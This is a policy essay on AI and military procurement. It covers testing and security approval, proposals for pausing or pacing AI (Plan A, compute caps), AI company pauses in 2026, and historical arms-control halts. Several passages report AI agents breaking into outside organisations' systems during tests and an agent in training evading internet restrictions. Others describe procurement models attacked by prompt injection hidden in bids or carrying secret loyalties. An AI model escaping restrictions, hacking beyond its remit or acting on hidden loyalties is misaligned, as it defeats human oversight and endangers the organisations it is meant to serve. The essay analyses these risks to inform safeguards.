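| Requirements and contracts | Drafting, legal checks, finding duplicate programmes | Officials deciding what they want and Congress paying for it |
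| Choosing a supplier | Comparing bids, checking claims against past results | Demonstrations of physical equipment |
| Testing | Simulated battles in large numbers, finding the cases most likely to fail | Live trials in bad weather, under jamming, with ordinary troops |
| Security approval | Reading all of the code, watching software as it runs | Finding loyalties hidden in a model, accepting the remaining risk |
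| Production | Planning, spotting shortages early | Building factories and getting scarce parts |
| Use in the field | Tutoring, drafting manuals | Practice, and new doctrine that units believe in |

Faster paperwork alone would not achieve much. Plumb and Horowitz write that AI can help produce a contract in hours instead of weeks. If drafting takes three weeks of a three-year purchase, cutting it to hours saves about 2 percent of the total time.

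Security approval looks more promising. Before software can run on a military network, officials have to certify that it won't endanger the network, and Kane and Chaudhry report that one approval can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting it done in under six months. Reviewers examine a fixed version of the software, and the supplier may have replaced it by the time they finish. Kane and Chaudhry would grant provisional approval early and then monitor the software continuously, which AI does well. They would not loosen the separate check on whether a system does what its supplier claims. This approach seems right because it speeds up the slowest paperwork without giving up evidence about how the product behaves.

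Simulation could shorten trials, but only for problems that somebody has thought to simulate. The Switchblade was weak against an enemy that its early tests had not represented well. Simulated jamming would have helped if the programmers had known how the Russians jam, but they would have learned that mainly from the front. Live trials would still be necessary, at least to correct the simulation.

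How much training troops need depends partly on what the military buys, since drones that fly themselves would take less skill to operate. The US Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, and the Marine Corps has courses of two to fifteen days, but a pilot in Ukraine needs about three months of training. Units also need new doctrine and organisation, which Replicator didn't provide with its drones. Even if AI drafted a manual overnight, a battalion would still have to rehearse it.

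Suppose live trials, production and training together took six months, and AI did everything else instantly. The process would meet the nine-month limit at a tenfold speed-up but miss the five-month limit at a thirtyfold one. A military could then meet the five-month limit only by buying things that are quick to build and learn, or by having factories and trained units ready before it knew exactly what equipment it would buy.

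An automated buyer would also be a new target for corrupt suppliers. Today a corrupt supplier has to fool or bribe many officials in different offices, who don't all make the same mistakes. If one model writes the requirements, scores the bids and checks the code, the supplier only has to fool that model. It could try prompt injection, which here means hiding instructions to the model in the bid it has to process. The model might also score its own developer's products higher, even if nobody intended it to.

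An automated buyer with a secret loyalty could write a requirement that only one company could meet, pass that company's product through the code check, and record that everything was in order. One compromised system would then let in many others. Officials would have to audit the buyer for hidden loyalties before trusting it, and they can't yet do that reliably for the weapons it is supposed to check.

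Some of the safeguards are familiar from accounting, where the person who approves a payment shouldn't also receive it. The military could use one company's model to choose a product and another company's to inspect it, and bar both companies from bidding. People could repeat a random sample of the checks by hand. The system could also keep records that its operators can't change, and send copies to Congress. These safeguards would use up some of the time that automation saves, though probably not much, since people would check only a sample. They would fail if the models shared a flaw, which is fairly likely when companies train on similar data and copy one another's methods.

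### Do commanders adopt what they trust?

Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds up adoption, because commanders use AI that has passed a test they trust and work around AI that hasn't. If they are right, the first and fourth requirements support each other, and a military would gain nothing by skipping its tests.

Their best example is the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis. But Steckler uses the case to show what happens without doctrine and training, so better test results might not have changed the captain's mind. Army helicopter crews stopped using the Shadow drone because they tried it and it didn't suit them. With more tests, they would presumably have learned this sooner, which would have saved money but not spread the Shadow any faster.

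There is also evidence, however, that commanders at war adopt a good deal that nobody has tested thoroughly. Kane and Chaudhry themselves report that American commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran campaign, with no public evaluation more recent than 2024. They cite a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at 10 percent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account. Ukraine approves drones after as little as two weeks of testing, and its soldiers use them by the thousand.

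Testing probably speeds adoption in peacetime, when officers have time to be sceptical and a failure could end a career. It matters less once people are desperate. Neither Kane and Chaudhry nor Steckler compares how quickly tested and untested systems spread, so the claim is plausible but unproven. The stronger argument for testing is that it shows commanders when they are wrong to trust a system. Hegseth's figures on deployment and use therefore can't show whether the military is ready for a delay to end, since troops may be using a system heavily just because it is available.

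Testing times also vary too much to continue the delay until every system has passed. Two weeks of trials for a cheap drone fit easily into a permitted lag of five months, while THAAD took 13 years from its first tests to its first fielded system. A government could require software and cheap drones to pass before the delay ends, since a faction with $10 billion would be most likely to buy those, and let the large systems follow later. It couldn't relax the loyalty checks for cheap drones, though. One faulty $1,000 drone is easy to throw away, but if all the drones share a hidden loyalty, every military unit that uses them would lose them at once.

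## How could the intelligence or industrial explosion be slowed?

A government could try to give its military time to catch up by limiting research that improves AI, restricting how people use existing AI, or slowing the construction of robots and factories. Most detailed plans focus on AI research because they are mainly meant to prevent a loss of control over AI. But weapons can keep improving after AI stops improving, so a plan that prevents a loss of control may still leave soldiers with equipment decades out of date.

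### When a pause in AI research comes too late

If governments freeze AI capabilities once AI can do most of a weapons engineer's job, the existing AI will still design weapons, and each new data centre will run more copies of it. The military could then fall further behind even during the freeze.

A government that limits only AI research has to act before AI can replace researchers. If it acts later, it must also limit how many copies of the AI people run or what they use them for. Acting early is harder politically because the danger still looks hypothetical. At that stage, AI also can't do much of the procurement work that the delay is meant to allow time for.

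The table sets out the main options. Several of them could operate together.

| Measure | Who acts | How to check it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at an agreed trigger | A government that promised in advance, ideally with others | Inspectors confirm that nobody is training new models | After a fixed time, unless governments extend it |
| Cap on training compute | One government or several | Counting chips and the hours they run | Governments raise the cap |
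| Limit on AI-run AI research | A regulator | Reading developers' internal records | The regulator relaxes its thresholds |
| Early access for the military | A developer, under a contract or a law | Comparing the military's model with the developer's own | Public release on a set date |
| Ban on unlicensed weapons research | Governments and AI developers | Records of what people ask models to do | One field at a time, as the military catches up |
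| Cap on robots, factories, energy or space industry | Governments, through permits | Site visits, electricity use, sales of parts | Governments issue more permits |

### A one-month pause

In a work-in-progress note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that the United States promise in advance to stop developing its most advanced AI for one month once the intelligence explosion begins. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI test results, investment figures and economic data.

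MacAskill wants the trigger to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that it can ignore threats from the others. But he wants it to come late enough that politicians can see the explosion coming and AI can help them work out what to do.

During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. MacAskill is thinking mainly of China and some European countries. He expects the United States to make most of the decisions, much as it wrote nearly all of the United Nations Charter. The agenda would include further AI development, new weapons of mass destruction, resources in space, and the rights of digital beings.

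A month is short enough that the United States could probably keep its lead, which is the main reason MacAskill thinks it might agree. The month would also give other countries less reason to steal American models or attack first. He suggests that AI researchers could add pressure by forming a union and refusing to do further research if the government broke its promise.

The plan depends on the explosion taking months or a few years, which MacAskill considers most likely. If it took only days or weeks, it might be mostly over before the delegates arrived, although a pause arranged in advance could start immediately. A reader commented under the note that the panel might also declare an explosion too readily, because AI had passed some test, when progress wasn't exploding.

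The convention's agenda includes how to protect democracy once machines have replaced soldiers and police. That overlaps with Davidson's worry about coups, but the note doesn't discuss how armed forces buy equipment. A one-month pause would do little for procurement by itself. After a long thirtyfold speed-up, stopping all technological progress for a month would cut a 90-year gap to 87.5 years, and MacAskill would stop only AI development. The convention would be more useful if it led to a longer slowdown, which he says is possible, and if its agenda included procurement.

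### Limiting compute or AI-run research

A fixed cap on training compute gets weaker every year, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate they have, a developer could get 27 times as much out of the permitted compute after three years. The cap would probably slow this improvement, since developers need compute to test new algorithms, but governments would have to keep lowering the cap to stop it altogether.

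In the discussion under AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter suggests severely restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve, and thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another thinks limits on data centres can't be enough, because researchers may publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI can run on modest hardware. He would punish people for spreading such ideas, as the United States already does with some radar and nuclear research. A third replies that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, which would make such a discovery less likely. Kokotajlo is open to restricting publication but thinks this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

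An efficient algorithm would be especially useful to a faction planning a coup, which could then do without the large data centres that inspectors watch. Restricting publication might keep the algorithm from the faction, but only the government and a few companies would then have it.

A regulator could instead limit the use of AI to do AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls its version "pacing". The regulator would work out which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the regulator would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers or developing new applications.

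This suits Davidson's purpose unusually well because it moves effort from inventing AI to helping people use it, and the military could be one of the customers. But the company could also use the freed chips to design weapons, so the regulator would have to control what they were used for. Inspectors would also have trouble telling AI research from ordinary software work, because engineers do much of both by writing code.

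### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, is a detailed story about what its six authors think the world should do. They call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why China might agree. Its leaders have their own fears about AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would help them. Together with *A short summary of AI 2040*, his account gives these steps:

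1. The two countries declare their computing facilities, and the whole world stops training new models while they negotiate.
2. They take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can inspect.
3. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on how capable AI may be. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate. Companies publish their research but keep their model weights private.
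4. In the mid-2030s the countries hold AI at about the level of the most brilliant people. They use millions to billions of copies to work on making AI safe, and on almost everything else.
5. Around 2040, if they are certain that AI is aligned, they give it final control over nuclear weapons and other matters of sovereignty. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards.

Plan A also considers Plan S, a complete shutdown. It is sympathetic to the idea but raises the concern that a shutdown would collapse within about a decade and start another race. Plan A lets AI keep advancing, partly because it expects the deal to fail eventually and aims to have alignment research well ahead by then. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, hopes instead that Plan A will lead to Plan S. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions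 to Plan A* (2026) quotes him as saying that Plan A probably wouldn't work as written but might produce evidence that persuades leaders to choose a shutdown.

Under a deal between America and China, each country would put its data centres where the other could easily destroy them, which would discourage cheating. America's would go in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

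Davidson thinks this threat is too weak for the danger the plan creates. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the plan holds back software while the world's compute keeps growing, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore go 25 times faster than it would have without a deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, or as little as a day, which is too fast for any procurement reform to keep up with.

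Davidson also doubts that either country would carry out the threat. If China destroyed America's data centres, America would destroy China's. Both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, because otherwise the cheater could quickly rebuild. He suggests giving very reliable AI the power to bomb data centres without human approval. That AI would be a military system that governments had to buy and trust, and a secret loyalty in it would be catastrophic.

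Davidson instead leans towards having governments start by banning new compute and new chip factories, while letting AI improve slowly through software. If this proved unsafe, they could add chips later, whereas owners would fiercely resist the destruction of chips they already had. But software is easier to steal than hardware, and large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer.

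His alternative looks better for a military with slow procurement. It would limit how many AI engineers can work on weapons, though better software would let the same chips run more of these engineers. It would also slow the chipmaking part of the industrial explosion.

Plan A doesn't make military procurement a test for raising the ceiling. Alexander says the countries go as fast as they safely can, because a long delay gives the deal more time to fail and gives cheaters more time to catch up. The plan does address the military balance between countries, which confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them monitor. Alexander calculates that if America grew 150 percent a year and China 100 percent, America's economy would be nine times the size of China's after ten years, which could start an arms race.

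Even so, technology changes enormously during the delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. A military that still took three years to buy a drone could fall far behind, even with superintelligence still years away. Plan A would protect it only if monitoring were good enough to catch anyone building an arsenal, or if governments separately limited weapons.

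### What can countries check?

AI chips are fairly easy to count because only a few companies design the best ones, a few factories make them, and most are in very large data centres. Under Plan A, inspectors follow new chips from the factory and use customer records to trace older ones. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

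Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. During a pause, a data centre would still be allowed to run finished models (inference) but not to train new ones. Inspectors would need to tell the two apart without seeing everything on the computers. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes devices that rival powers would install in each other's facilities for this purpose. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Until then, a deal would have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching off chips or having inspectors on site.

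Inspections also have drawbacks for the country that allows them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, warns that verification could leak sensitive information. It also acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, but still favors the treaty over a race, which it considers more dangerous.

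The AI Futures Project thinks a country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That is more reassuring about superintelligence than about weapons, because AI engineers might design many weapons without ever improving themselves. As an illustration, if all of a country's chips could run ten million AI engineers, 1.5 percent of them could run 150,000, provided the hidden site had a copy of a capable model.

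Permitted data centres are also a problem, because even an approved model could be designing cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to read the model's work to find out, and few governments would let a rival do that. Davidson adds that a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. If the inspectors took several days to notice the cheating, they might be too late.

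The countries could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to raise the ceiling. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that people still have to judge what inspectors find. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains at length how to make compute visible but has no actual procedures for making decisions.

Tying the delay to procurement would make such quarrels worse. If the delay ended only when both armed forces could adopt new weapons quickly, each country would have to show its rival how quickly it could do so. Generals would want to keep that secret, and the rival might see fast procurement as a threat. A treaty between America and China therefore probably couldn't use procurement as its official test. Each government could still apply the test privately before agreeing to go faster.

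### Helping the military first, and restricting weapons research

A government could reduce the gap without slowing AI research by giving the military each new model before the public gets it. This could remove the part of the military's lag that comes from companies keeping new models to themselves. Companies already stagger access for safety reasons. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full hacking abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers.

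Delaying a model's public release doesn't restrain the company that made it, and early access might help a clique inside the government. It would be safer to give early access to the people who defend military networks, and to let Congress or independent testers use the same model. Early access also does little for equipment that takes years to build.

A ban on unlicensed weapons research would be more direct. AI developers would train their models to refuse to design weapons except for official projects, and keep records that inspectors could search for attempts to evade the ban. Medical research and most other work could continue at full speed. In his criticism of Plan A, Davidson suggests a similar restriction, under which AI systems worldwide would refuse to look for weaknesses in the treaty's inspections. He admits this is tricky, because people strengthening the inspections have to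 study the same weaknesses.

A ban on AI models helping with weapons research would be hard to apply because much of the same work has civilian uses. A better motor can go into a delivery drone or an attack drone, and a programmer who finds a security flaw can repair it or exploit it. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to many honest engineers. *A short summary of AI 2040* also notes that users can easily remove refusals from models that anyone can download. Even if a company kept its model private, its leaders could run a copy that had never been trained to refuse. The ban would therefore be most useful against outsiders who rent AI from a company. To stop the company itself, inspectors would need access to its computers and records.

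### Limiting robots and factories

An industrial explosion would be easier for governments to monitor than an intelligence explosion, because large factories, power stations and rocket launches are hard to hide. Governments could slow it by requiring permits for new robot factories, rationing electricity, or limiting who may build in space.

Plan A includes some of these measures. A reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote about "severe limits on AI progress and robot production" that governments negotiate. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes auctions of permits for new compute and robots. MacAskill thinks his convention could slow AI indirectly by restricting energy use, and could also delay the race for resources in space.

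Slowing industry may be enough when an attacker needs a large number of weapons. A rival that started with a hundredth of the military's industrial capacity would catch up in nearly seven years if its capacity doubled every year. If permits slowed the doubling to once every four years, catching up would take about 27 years. Police would have much longer to notice what the rival was building, and the military would have longer to buy defences.

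The limits would have to cover what factories make as well as how many there are. Otherwise a company could convert an existing car or drone plant to weapons. The limits would also have to start early. Davidson warns that once there are billions of robots, they could quickly build more chip factories, which would supply more data centres. A government that waited until then would have to take robots away from their owners, whereas earlier it could have refused a permit.

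None of these measures stops attackers who hack the military's command network or hijack robots it already owns, and a larger robot army makes hijacking more dangerous. Rationing electricity might hinder them if it forced data centres to close, but they might need only one. To delay these attackers, a government has to limit AI itself or its use for hacking.

A limit on production would also slow the official military, which needs factories to replace its old equipment. Exempting military factories would solve that, but a government clique could then disguise its own factory as a military one. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring its approval for each exemption and sending its own inspectors.

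Companies would strongly resist a limit on robots. Davidson notes that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its products. Firms that expected to double their output every year would have even more to lose than Nvidia did.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026 after accidents. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

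In another incident on 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters later reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

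Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused the riskier parts of one kind of training for several weeks. But most of its research continued, and METR still found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

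These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days when it has an obvious reason. They are weak evidence that anyone could stop for years. Each company chose what to pause and when to restart, and its rivals had no duty to join. OpenAI's first pause didn't prevent another escape a few weeks after training resumed. *The end of voluntary pauses* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only with a significant lead over its competitors. A pause to let procurement catch up would be even harder to start, because slow purchasing doesn't cause the kind of accident that forces a company to act.

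Company leaders have asked for more coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

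The AI Futures Project has also considered what the US could do alone. In August it published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the project's blog.

President Trump has refused to slow AI. The Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it and said the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes". On 29 September, he and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets out internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for companies, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

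America and China have made a little more progress. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Neither country agreed to limit compute or to let the other inspect its data centres, which Plan A would require first.

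## What happened when states held back military technology before?

In each of the best-known cases, states halted one military activity for up to about fifteen years, while technology in general carried on. They banned bombing from balloons, stopped building battleships and paused nuclear tests. A civilian pause in genetic engineering is also useful to consider, because researchers used the time to solve the problem that had made them stop.

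| Case | What stopped | How long | How others could check | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | Dropping explosives from the air in wars between signatories | 1900 to 1905 | No inspections, but bombing is obvious | The ban lapsed, and the main air powers refused to renew it |
| Battleships | Starting new ships, with a few exceptions | 1922 to 1936 | Reports between governments, and ships too big to hide | Japan withdrew |
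| Nuclear tests | All tests by the three nuclear powers of 1958 | Nearly three years | Instruments abroad, which were weak on underground tests | The Soviet Union resumed |
| Recombinant DNA | A few kinds of experiment | About seven months | Colleagues' knowledge of one another's work | Scientists agreed on safety rules |

### A slow army asks for a freeze

In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II of Russia invited other governments to a conference on limiting armaments, which met at The Hague the next year. The historian Geoffrey Best writes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that one motive was to avoid having to match the new artillery Austria was buying. Germany and France had already paid for better guns, according to Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907). The reference publisher EBSCO adds that Russia's finance minister hoped a ten-year halt would bring the leading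 armies down to Russia's level.

Russia's plan for field guns is the closest precedent for Davidson's delay. It would have barred armies from adopting a gun better than the best one then in use, while letting armies with worse guns catch up. Russia was short of money, whereas Davidson worries about slow procedures, but the remedy is nearly the same. No country voted for the plan, and even Russia abstained. Armies that had just bought the best guns would have given up their lead and received nothing in return.

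The Russians also wanted every army to keep its existing type of rifle. The delegates tried to define a type by details such as the weight and speed of the bullet, but they couldn't agree on when an improved rifle became a new type. When inspection came up, a Dutch delegate called it "an insult to the honour of States" to suppose that they might cheat, and a German officer agreed. Software changes far more often than rifles did, and a government that tried to freeze "new military technology" today would still have to settle what counts as new and how to check compliance.

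### Balloons and the five-year limit

The delegates did agree about balloons. The treaty, listed in the Red Cross (ICRC) database as *Declaration (IV,1)*, banned dropping bombs or firing projectiles from balloons or similar new inventions for five years. It applied only in wars between signatories, and ceased to apply if a non-signatory joined the war. It restricted use but not research, so inventors could continue as before. The Wright brothers made their first powered flights in 1903, while the ban was in force.

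A sub-committee first voted for a permanent ban. William Crozier, an American army captain, persuaded the full committee to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were too inaccurate to be of military use and would kill bystanders, but that better aircraft might change this. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) notes that one later commentator says Crozier fought for a permanent ban. The conference records indicate that he argued against one.

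The ban expired in September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. When a second conference discussed renewing it in 1907, thirty countries were in favour, five against and nine abstained, as Papers Past's *The Peace Convention* reported at the time. The majority made little difference because most countries with aircraft were outside it. France, which led the world in military aviation, opposed renewal. Germany had a large fleet of airships, and Russia was building one quickly. None of the three signed the new declaration, and neither did Italy, whose pilots dropped bombs from aeroplanes in Libya in 1911. Britain and the United States signed, but had hardly any military aircraft to give up.

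The new ban was to last until a third conference, which never met, so it is still formally in force. Even so, the US War Department announced in 1942 that the ban "is not binding and will not be observed". Ukraine has recently sent cheap balloons carrying explosives and drones into Russia, and the Lieber Institute article recommends that the United States formally withdraw from the ban so that it can use similar weapons. Best observes that the only weapons countries have banned universally are those that major powers thought they could do without. The balloon ban fits this pattern, since governments gave up bombing from the air when it was nearly useless and resumed it once it worked.

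### The battleship holiday

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building huge new battleships that they could hardly afford. They met France and Italy in Washington, and in February 1922 the five agreed to start no new capital ships (battleships and the faster, lighter-armoured battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions, including two ships for Britain. They also agreed to scrap many older ships and set a long-term limit for each fleet.

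| Country | Capital ships, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The three largest navies therefore had a ratio of 5:5:3 in both kinds of ship. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, so the ships could not keep growing once building restarted (FCDO, 1924).

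Japan accepted a limit of three fifths of the American tonnage partly because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. In an unrestricted race, America's much larger industry would probably have left Japan with an even smaller share.

The treaty provided for no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it began a replacement ship and how large it would be. This duty also covered warships built for countries outside the treaty, according to the copy at the National Library of New Zealand. Compliance was easier to verify than it would be for software, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard where thousands of people can see it.

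Navies put their effort into ships that the halt didn't cover. A warship of up to 10,000 tons with guns no larger than 8 inches did not count as a capital ship, and the treaty didn't limit how many a country could have. All five navies soon built cruisers as close to 10,000 tons as they could. The treaty did limit carriers, but according to a U.S. Navy history, countries had already used most of their battleship allowances and little of their carrier allowances, which left room for new carriers. The treaty also let each country turn two capital ships into carriers. Japan chose the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Carriers would have improved anyway as aircraft did, but the treaty gave admirals a reason to build them early.

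In 1930 the same countries met in London and extended the halt to the end of 1936, according to the treaty text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. They also limited the cruisers of the three largest navies. By then many Japanese officers saw their lower ratio as a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. Later that year Japan began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

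The halt on building battleships was the longest and most successful of the three military halts. But battleships were a mature weapon and easy to count, and the governments already wanted to save money on them. Nobody tried to slow the improvement of aircraft, which eventually made battleships obsolete.

### A nuclear pause without a treaty

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure to respond, according to the National Security Archive. People in many countries feared radioactive fallout. President Eisenhower announced an American pause from 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would not test either, and Britain joined them. The three countries signed no agreement. France, which had no part in the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

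Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva were trying to write a treaty, and inspection was the main obstacle. Instruments could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake. In June 1957 the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to inspections, but Time's *Test Ban Chronology* notes that Moscow wouldn't say how many it would allow. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) says Soviet leaders feared that spies would discover how much the Soviet Union had exaggerated its arsenal.

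The Japan Times' *Threat of nuclear tests hasn't died* (2011) describes weapons establishments pushing hard throughout the pause to resume testing. Britain seems to have been an exception. Moore found no archival evidence of strong lobbying by British scientists or the military, and found that the government was very reluctant to test again (*The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*).

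On 31 August 1961, soon after work began on the Berlin Wall, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb the next day, and two months later it set off one of about fifty megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. President Kennedy said the Soviets had acted "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", as quoted in Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. Although this accusation came from a rival, it is plausible because a country can hardly organise such a long series of tests at short notice.

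The United States carried out a small underground test within about two weeks of the Soviet Union resuming testing. It didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union, according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Testing in Atmosphere with Medium-Sized Explosion*. The Soviet Union therefore gained several months because it had prepared to restart and the United States hadn't. If technology advanced thirty times as fast as it used to, eight months would bring as much progress as 20 years once did.

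Diplomats interviewed for ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recall that the Soviet Union at first wanted to tie a test ban to general disarmament, and that the governments later agreed to separate the two. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left underground tests legal, which removed the need for inspectors. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union had set off more than 550 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it didn't stop the development of new warheads, and the United States kept testing underground until 1992.

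### Why seven months were enough for biologists

In the early 1970s a few biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared they might accidentally give a common bacterium a cancer gene or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop the experiments that Berg's group thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made bacteria more toxic or harder to kill with drugs. Other research on DNA could continue.

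Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed". Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this presumably means that no breach came to light. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that experiments that seemed more dangerous would need more precautions, from sealed rooms to weakened bacteria that couldn't live outside the laboratory. Research then resumed.

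The small size of the field helped. The technique was only a few years old when the conference met, as Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar, and few laboratories could use it. Their leaders knew one another, relied largely on public grants and wanted to publish their results, so a scientist would have had trouble profiting from ignoring the pause. The organisers were also stopping their own work, which made it harder to accuse them of holding back competitors.

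There was also little money at stake yet. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early experiment alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. But Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was founded only in 1976, a year after the pause ended. A few years later, companies with investors might have been much harder to persuade to pause.

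Berg told an interviewer in 1977 that the decision had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would say if he faced the choice again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. By then the public controversy was much larger than the scientists had expected, and the accidents they had feared had not happened. That could mean that the rules worked or that the danger had been small from the start.

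### Lessons for a procurement delay

Substitution is the most consistent pattern in the military cases. Admirals who couldn't build battleships built carriers, and bomb designers who couldn't test in the atmosphere tested underground. If a government limited AI research, weapons designed by existing AI would become a similar substitute, and the government would need to decide in advance which substitutes it could tolerate.

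Technology kept advancing during these halts, so their length matters less than it might seem. A pause of nearly three years, like the nuclear one, would almost close a gap created by Davidson's three-year lag, but only if all technological progress stopped, and in 1958 the laboratories stayed open. The battleship halt lasted longer than the roughly 12 years a major American weapons programme takes, but naval aviation changed enormously in that time.

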